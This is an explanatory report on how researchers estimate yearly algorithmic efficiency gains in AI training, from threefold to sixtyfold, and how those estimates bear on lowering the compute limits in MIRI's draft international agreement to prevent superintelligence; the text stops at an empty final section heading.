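# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains to decide when an international compute limit should be lowered

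## Why would a limit on training compute have to fall over time?

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the amount of computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups have proposed making such a limit the centre of an international treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The danger comes from what a trained model can do, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. If the limit never changed, the models it permitted would become more capable every year. Keeping their capabilities constant would mean lowering the limit, which requires an estimate of how fast training methods are improving.

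### Why the proposals count operations

Current AI models are neural networks, which contain a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the network, measures the error, changes the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle many times. A single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of FLOP performed during training. These totals are written as powers of ten, so raising the exponent by one means ten times as much compute. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a yardstick, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand chips would need about twelve days.

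A treaty can use training compute as a proxy for capability because, with the same methods, more compute generally gives a more capable model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, would rather limit capability itself. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model, whereas a compute limit can apply before training. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that regulators can estimate training compute before a run and verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford runs of that size.

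Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, though. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded oversight of AI systems, lets a high FLOP count move a system into a stricter tier but never lets a low count exempt it from one. One problem is that a model can also gain ability from inference, the computation it uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or draws many answers and combines them. Better training methods also increase the capability that a given FLOP count produces.

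An efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, illustrates this with a graph on which capability rises with training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, so that any given level of capability takes less compute. A developer who uses the same amount of compute as before also gets a better model, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both ways. The gains come from new network designs, better procedures for adjusting the parameters and better training data. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of them, which would make the usual phrase "algorithmic progress" somewhat misleading.

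### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text built on a compute limit is a complete draft by four MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence until the work can proceed safely, possibly for decades. Existing models could stay in use.

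The draft bans any training run above a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. For a run between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the state concerned must report the code, the data and the expected FLOP beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

A separate Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that already exist. Developers usually pre-train a model on a large body of general data, then post-train it for particular tasks, often by rewarding good answers. The draft treats any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models' parameters had been released openly, and no treaty could recover the copies, but it could still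 stop people from substantially modifying them with large amounts of new training.

The draft treaty sets its Strict Threshold at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft describes as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. The treaty would therefore forbid training runs of a size that companies had already carried out, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required naval powers to scrap warships they had already built. The draft sets the limit this low because models below 10^24 FLOP are not expected to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because the gap provides "a buffer against algorithmic progress". It says that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and errs on the low side because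 a limit set too high could do far more harm than one set too low.

The Monitored Threshold is based on hardware. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that the draft leaves outside monitored facilities. The technical body that administers the treaty's limits could also examine the models developers train between the two thresholds, and notice if training was becoming more efficient in spite of the treaty. All these numbers are offered as best guesses, and the draft lets the technical body change them, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

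### What a fixed limit would permit

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a figure they take from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Suppose this rate continues and the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP. After one year, a run at the limit produces a model that would have taken 3×10^24 FLOP at the start, so a developer could legally train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3. After two years, a run at the limit produces a model that would have taken 9×10^24 FLOP at the start, which is more than any of the three models above needed. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run at a limit L after t years matches an original run of L × g^t, and the limit that would keep capability constant is L / g^t.

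| Years since the limit took effect | Original run that a 10^24 run now matches | Limit that would hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10^24 FLOP | 1×10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9×10^24 | 1.1×10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7×10^25 | 3.7×10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 8.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^22 | 9 days |

The last column extends the draft's own estimate of how fast sixteen H100s can train. It bears on a problem that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) separates from the first. Lowering the threshold is the remedy for better methods on monitored clusters, but nobody can check whether clusters too small for monitoring comply. By the fourth year, sixteen unmonitored chips could do in nine days what had originally taken them two years. The treaty would then have to shrink the permitted cluster as well, and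 Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

How long the buffer lasts depends on two unknowns, the yearly gain and the scale at which danger begins. If, for illustration, danger began at 10^25 FLOP with 2025 methods, the buffer would be tenfold, and a threefold yearly gain would use it up in about two years. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain from threefold to sixtyfold. A sixtyfold gain would use up the same buffer in under seven months.

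The draft is designed to prevent this. It prohibits research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and it restricts runs above the Monitored Threshold to techniques on an approved list. If those rules worked perfectly, the limit could stay where it was. But the draft is written on the expectation that methods will improve before any agreement takes effect, and it provides for progress that happens despite the ban. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement about 7.2-fold, nearly two years of gains at the average rate. A treaty that lowered its limit by a fixed fraction each year could therefore fall behind after a single discovery.

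### Terms for the decline

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3×10^24 FLOP in 2025 terms. The second column of the table lists effective compute.

The compute-equivalent gain of a single algorithmic improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to achieve the same effect without it. In an example from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a gain of 2× means that developers reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) with half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function of scale, so that if the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C/f(C). An improvement may be worth 2× in a small run and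 10× in a large one, in which case a multiplier quoted without its scale is incomplete.

The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed capability to fall by half. A halving time of T months means that efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of eight months for pre-training, which is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, though most writers round this to three.

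The last pair of terms, catch-up gain and frontier gain, matters most for a treaty. MIRI's Aaron Scher distinguishes them in a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The catch-up gain is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls, including any help from existing models. If one developer first reaches a test score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10^24, the catch-up gain is tenfold. The frontier gain is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. If the leading developer uses 10^25 FLOP two years in a row and the second model beats all earlier ones, the improvement came from better methods.

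Catch-up can be faster than the frontier gain because followers can train on the stronger model's outputs (distillation), may be able to copy its methods, and know that the goal is reachable. Catch-up is also easier to measure, since release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute are enough. To measure the frontier gain, researchers have to estimate how well the old methods would have done with more compute than anyone gave them.

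Dozens of existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so under a limit at that level, better methods would first let developers reproduce abilities that already exist. How quickly they could do so depends on the catch-up gain. The draft allows those abilities, since it leaves existing models in use. It is mainly meant to address models that go beyond them, and how soon a run under the limit could produce one depends on the frontier gain.

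### Other proposals, and the law so far

MIRI's draft is one of several proposals in which the limit is expected to change. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for global compute thresholds and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI safety recommendations South Korea* also calls for lowering thresholds periodically, citing better hardware as well as better algorithms. Faster chips make 10^24 FLOP cheaper, so more people can afford it, while better algorithms make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable.

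Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe in more detail how a revision might work. An expert panel would meet regularly and use a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel could adjust the threshold. They reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests miss unknown dangers, but consider them good enough for calibrating a compute limit if the panel adds a substantial safety margin. They don't specify which tests the panel should use.

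No government appears to have adopted a ceiling of this kind. In the regimes that *Beyond Training* surveyed in September 2026, crossing a compute threshold places obligations on the developer but does not make the training illegal. The most concrete of these regimes is the European Union's AI Act. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the Act's FLOP threshold by delegated act, without taking the change through the full Parliament.

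## Where does the estimate of threefold yearly gains come from?

The threefold yearly gain in MIRI's draft treaty comes from a statistical study of language models, which adapted a method that researchers first used on image recognition. The image work is easier to follow, and its problems led researchers to fit a formula instead of comparing old and new models directly.

### Early measurements in image recognition

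In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network whose success at labelling photographs set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the correct label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of later networks and counted the FLOP each one used to reach that score, multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the whole set. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, which is 44 times less compute. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Over the same period, Moore's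 law, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have given about 11-fold.

Small decisions changed the result considerably. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the newer networks' training steps, which alone often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. The gain varied by task too, and in machine translation they estimated a 61-fold reduction in compute over three years, a halving every six months.

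A deeper problem is that the method doesn't count the gain from AlexNet itself, because no earlier model had reached its score. Measuring that gain would require knowing how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, and nobody ever ran them at that scale. Hernandez and Brown thought 44-fold might be a strong underestimate for this reason. They suggested using scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training, to estimate how much compute those runs would have needed.

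In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed how much a fixed accuracy target distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet with a single guess, an easy target, halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months. Older methods can reach an easy target with more compute, so newer methods look only moderately better. A hard target may be almost out of reach for older methods however much compute they use, and then nearly all the improvement counts as better methods.

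"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" fitted one formula to 124 published models instead of tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed target. The formula related each model's accuracy to its training compute, its number of training images and its year of publication. The effect of the year, with compute and data held constant, represented better methods. Dividing it by the effect of compute shows how much extra compute a year of better methods was worth. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to 10-fold. The paper assumed a constant rate of progress because it had too few models to estimate a changing one, and it warned against reading the result as evidence that the pace was constant.

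### From a scaling law to a halving time

Ho and colleagues carried this approach over to language models in 2024. Their starting point was a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published two years earlier, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss per token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments.

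The law as it stands describes one set of methods. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the year Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y0))

A later model with N parameters then performs like an earlier one with N_eff parameters, and the same goes for data. Substituting these into the scaling law makes the size term shrink by a constant proportion each year, at a rate a = α × α′, and the data term at a rate b = β × β′. Fitting the formula to real models gives values for α, β, a and b. Two halving times follow, one for the parameters needed to reach a given loss and one for the data:

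T_N = (α/a) × ln 2 and T_D = (β/b) × ln 2

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so compute C is about 6ND. When two quantities grow exponentially, the growth rate of their product is the sum of their growth rates. A halving time is inversely proportional to a growth rate, so the reciprocals add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The central estimates in the first version of the study were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. With these values, the parameters needed would take almost 12 years to halve, and the data needed about 9.2 months. Together they give a halving time for compute of about 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report from many repeated fits.

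In this example nearly all the gain comes from better use of data, but that split is unreliable. Neither a nor b is statistically significantly different from zero, and a larger estimate of one comes with a smaller estimate of the other. The study estimates the combined rate much more precisely than its two parts. It also cannot separate better training data from better use of the same data, so part of what it calls algorithmic progress may be cleaner and better chosen text.

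### The models and the choice of formula

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. All had a perplexity score on at least one of three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had the date, parameter count and amount of training data that the formula needs. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, so that papers with many variants would not dominate the fit.

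The researchers deliberately left out some kinds of model, including distilled models, which they expected to follow a different scaling law. The exclusion makes sense for studying training methods, but it means the estimate misses part of the catch-up gain.

The formula could take many forms. Better methods might save parameters, data or both. The constants might differ between the three texts, and the exponents might change over time. Ho and colleagues wrote down 15 versions of the formula and combined each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, giving about 90 specifications. To compare them, they fitted each specification to all the models except one, predicted the loss of the left-out model, and repeated this for every model.

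They preferred a structure in which A and B differ between the texts while the exponents and rates of progress are shared. It explained about 91% of the variation in models not used to fit it. Another structure predicted marginally better, but it had more constants and gave each text its own rate of progress, and they wanted a single rate. They also set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and found that including it made little difference to the halving time.

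The estimate can change a lot with the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler formula in which loss depends only on total compute, and it gave halving times of roughly one to five months. They had good reasons to reject it, since it made poor predictions for unseen models and implied that a model with a single parameter could perform well if it processed enough text. But nobody could have known from the data on compute alone that those fast rates were wrong.

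### How uncertain the figure is

With the preferred formula, Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, in which they drew a new random sample from the same collection of models, refitted the formula, and repeated this 100 times. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate depends on which models were in the collection.

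Bootstrapping one formula can't show how much the result depends on the formula, so the stated error leaves out that uncertainty. Several formulas, including some with changing exponents, explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in unseen models, yet they gave different halving times. Researchers chose among them by how accurately they predicted loss, but a formula can predict loss well and still credit too much of the improvement to better methods and too little to scale.

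To allow for this, Ho and colleagues pooled the results of the ten best specifications. The median halving time barely moved, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. That corresponds to yearly gains of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold. The highest gain is so large because the yearly gain rises more and more steeply as the halving time gets shorter. Cutting the halving time from 14 months to 13 raises the yearly gain only from about 1.8-fold to 1.9-fold, while cutting it from 2.5 months to 1.5 raises the gain from about 28-fold to 256-fold.

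For the version published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors. They also pooled the best version of each structure instead of the ten best specifications overall. The preferred formula's halving time fell to 6.1 months. The table compares the two versions, with halving times converted into yearly gains.

| Version and method | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
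|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) |
| First version, ten best specifications | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9-fold (1.6 to 256) |
| Published version, preferred formula | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 3.9-fold (1.8 to 32) |
| Published version, best version of each structure | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 3.0-fold (1.4 to about 10,000) |

Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt the very short halving times, which correspond to the highest of these figures. Their published abstract gives a halving time of about eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI later restated this as a threefold gain per year with a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which is the same interval converted, although it calls this a 95% interval. The threefold figure is therefore a fair summary of the middle of the range. The slow end is fairly stable at around 1.4-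 to 1.8-fold, but the fast end depends almost entirely on which formulas one accepts.

The difference affects how far a limit would be lowered. Suppose a treaty body sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP and, a year later, wants to lower it enough to hold capability constant. The first version's central estimate would put the new limit at 3.7×10^23 FLOP, with an interval from 1.6×10^23 to 5.6×10^23. With the ten pooled specifications, the lower end drops to 3.9×10^21, which is below the draft's Monitored Threshold.

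The choice of how to count training data changed even the central estimate. Some developers train a model on the same text many times, in a few cases hundreds of times. Ho and colleagues' preferred analysis counts only the size of the dataset, not the repetition. When they counted every token processed, the halving time dropped from 6.1 months to 3.0, a 16-fold gain per year. When they gave repeated text less credit, it was 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how they treated models whose number of passes was unknown. They kept to dataset size for simplicity and because repetition brings diminishing returns. But a compute limit counts every operation, including those used on repeated text, so the preferred measure doesn't quite match what a treaty would regulate.

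Ho and colleagues also made a direct check that needs no formula. They took a well-known model, looked for later models with about the same perplexity, and plotted how much compute each had used. In the first version of their paper, the halving times were 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, or gains of 1.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year. The published version has only two reference models, with halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or about twofold and 1.7-fold a year. Each estimate rests on a handful of models and depends on the reference model, as Erdil and Besiroglu's results for images suggest it would. The estimates support a yearly gain of a few fold, but not the extreme rates at the top of the table.

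### The transformer and the 22,000-fold total

The formula's smooth exponential averages over improvements of very different sizes. The largest one that Ho and colleagues measured individually was the transformer, introduced in 2017. Their dataset contained 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. To calculate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, they added a factor to the formula that lowers the predicted loss for transformers.

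In the first version, Ho and colleagues found that a transformer's loss was typically 4.6% lower. Matching that improvement by scale alone would take 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The published figure is 9.6 times (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Both figures assume a run of 10^25 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, the draft's Monitored Threshold, the first version gives 6.6 times, so most of the advantage would remain in much smaller runs.

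To estimate how fast methods improved apart from the transformer, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the non-transformer models alone, but this halved their data. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods were getting worse, so this result can't establish that there was any progress.

A second one-off improvement was the Chinchilla law, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, and that the same compute would go further with smaller models and more text. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.75-fold for a training run the size of GPT-2's and fourfold for one the size used for PaLM, a much larger Google model. They cut these estimates to 1.25-fold and 1.6-fold in the published version,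 even though the gain can be calculated directly from two known formulas.

If compute requirements halve about every 7.5 months, they fall about 22,000-fold in the nine years from 2014 to 2023. This widely known total is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never observed a saving of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their collection. The total is also sensitive to the halving time, since 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold.

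Nobody has seen such a saving, but seeing one would have required training a model with the methods of 2014 and an enormous amount of compute, which no one did. Ho and colleagues also suggest that some improvements may work only at large scale and others may stop helping there. They say their study gives no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one. The small experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a total gain of only about eightfold.

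### What the study could not measure

The study covers only pre-training, not gains from post-training or from techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step. It therefore doesn't measure how quickly the draft's separate limit on post-training would become less effective. Estimates based on benchmark scores, such as the one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, include some of these gains and are much higher.

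The data are sparse before 2017, and most of the models are small by today's standards. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Most of the evidence therefore comes from runs too small for the draft treaty to monitor.

The most serious difficulty is that each new generation of models was both larger and built with newer methods. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A statistical fit has to separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, and the result depends on how strongly loss responds to compute. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had found an exponent of about −0.3 for the part of the loss that scale can remove. If better methods reduce that part by 5% in a year, matching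 the reduction through scale alone would take 2.8 times as much compute with an exponent of −0.05, but only 1.2 times as much with −0.3. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap between the exponents to the range of their data. The two laws have similar slopes over most of that range, so a fit can hardly distinguish them, but they diverge strongly above 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's limits lie.

Changes in how researchers tested their models add to the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one reconstruction of a small GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without making the dataset larger, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That equals almost four years of progress at the estimated rate. Ho and colleagues expect this to have affected only a few models. When they restricted the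 fit to the roughly 85% of models whose training data included the benchmark's training text, the halving time was 5.7 months, close to the main result.

The method also can't show whether progress has recently sped up or slowed down. Ho and colleagues compared the rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each of these years, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they had too few models to detect a moderate change. A technical body that used this method to revise a limit every year would in effect be applying a ten-year average, and could miss a sudden advance until long after developers had adopted it.

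Anson Ho, one of the study's two first authors, discussed another weakness in an article for Epoch AI in February 2026. The formula makes progress depend only on the date, which wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed the numbers very little.

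Other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a guess and a calculation from prices are weak checks on a study of training compute. Ho thinks the evidence supports "several times per year" but is too poor for anyone to say confidently that the rate is threefold. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is now about tenfold.

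## Why do newer estimates run from threefold to sixtyfold a year?

The threefold figure covers pre-training up to 2023 and is based on how well models predict text. Two studies from December 2025 instead used finished models' test scores, which reflect some of the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at 16-fold or 57-fold, depending on how he averages his results.

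These estimates imply very different treaty limits. To hold capability constant, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall after one year to 3.3×10^23 if the gain were threefold, 1.7×10^23 if it were sixfold, and 1.8×10^22 if it were 57-fold. The last figure is barely above the draft's Monitored Threshold.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing models. Each one distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Models improve so fast that most benchmarks stop being informative within a year or two, and models from different years often have no benchmark in common.

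For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and four co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind joined many benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because each model has scores on several benchmarks and each benchmark has scores from several models, all the capabilities and difficulties can be solved for together. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

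On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so it made no assumption about the pace of progress. It assumed that one number can describe a model's abilities, which is only roughly true. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding benchmark than the scale predicts and worse on one that uses images.

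### From capability scores to a yearly gain

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

The constant k is how much capability extra compute adds. Everything else, including better data and better algorithms, goes into b, which the paper calls algorithmic quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k is hard because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Ho and his co-authors therefore compared models that a developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units.

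With that k, they calculated b for the other models. Among models at the frontier of capability, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The result fits the overall trend reasonably well. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which would add 0.27 units with this k. Compute and better methods would then each account for about half of the yearly improvement.

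The estimate depends on 12 models from one company, and the results differ across its three model families. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold yearly gain, because a lower k means that compute helps less and better methods must explain more of the improvement. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different and had no strong reason to drop it. They report a range from 1-fold to 50-fold across the three families.

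The calculation also assumes that k stays constant. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested a similar assumption on scores from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Extra compute helped somewhat more in each later period than in 2022–23, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The baseline effect was 0.64 with a standard error of 0.25, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable change.

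Other reasonable choices gave other answers from the same data:

- Including distilled models added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family and gave about fivefold a year.
- Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7-fold, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.5. This probably credits compute with some of the gains from better methods, since the two grew together.
- Adding the release date to that regression gave 20-fold, with an interval from 7 to 40.
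- Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, gave ninefold, with estimates from 3 to 40.

The paper also includes a direct check that doesn't need k. The check starts with the first model in a band of capability 0.3 units wide, adds each later model in the band that used less compute than all the ones before it, and fits a line through these models. Ten overlapping bands gave yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. The two highest results, 300-fold and 400-fold, came from neighbouring bands that share most of their range.

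This direct check can go badly wrong over short periods. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, the annual gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. The paper treats the check as less reliable than its main method and puts it in an appendix.

### Scher's lines through the most efficient models

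Scher disagrees and thinks the direct method is better, because it used more models than the 12 used to estimate k and needs no theory of how capability depends on compute. He also objects to leaving out distilled models, since developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones.

For his own estimate, Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and test scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes. He set a threshold at every five points on the index. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope is the rate of catch-up at that level.

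| Index score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
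| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6-fold |

The median of these gains is 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the slopes, giving no weight to thresholds of 50 and above. The result was 57-fold, a halving time of about two months, which he rounded to 60-fold in his title. The 60-fold figure is also the top of the range that Barnett cites.

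The weighted mean depends heavily on the 30,000-fold result at a score of 45. Removing that result lowers the mean to about 25-fold, and also removing the 210-fold result at a score of 25 lowers it to about 17-fold. The line at 45 starts with Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve by a factor of ten in that week, though the line remains extremely steep even without Grok 3.

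He left out one model at a time to test how much each line depends on any single model. At a score of 10, where only three models define the line, the yearly gain ranged from 1.2-fold to ten million-fold. At a score of 20, with eight models over more than two years, it stayed between about 8-fold and 33-fold. That line is probably the best supported of the twelve, and its 9-fold gain is among the lower ones. The lines at lower scores all start with GPT-4, because the data contain no weaker models from before 2023. An earlier model had probably reached a score of 5 with less compute, which would make the measured gain at that score too high.

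As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months later, took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP and scored higher. An 11-fold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 47-fold a year, close to the weighted mean. Part of the newer model's higher score came from reasoning at length before answering, and it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests. But Scher found the two models very close in ability even before post-training, so reasoning does not explain the whole efficiency gain. This is only one pair of models, and he chose it partly because both were unusually efficient for their time.

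After taking other studies into account, Scher expected a catch-up gain of about 20-fold over the following year, rather than 57-fold. His 80% interval ran from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### The objections and the reruns

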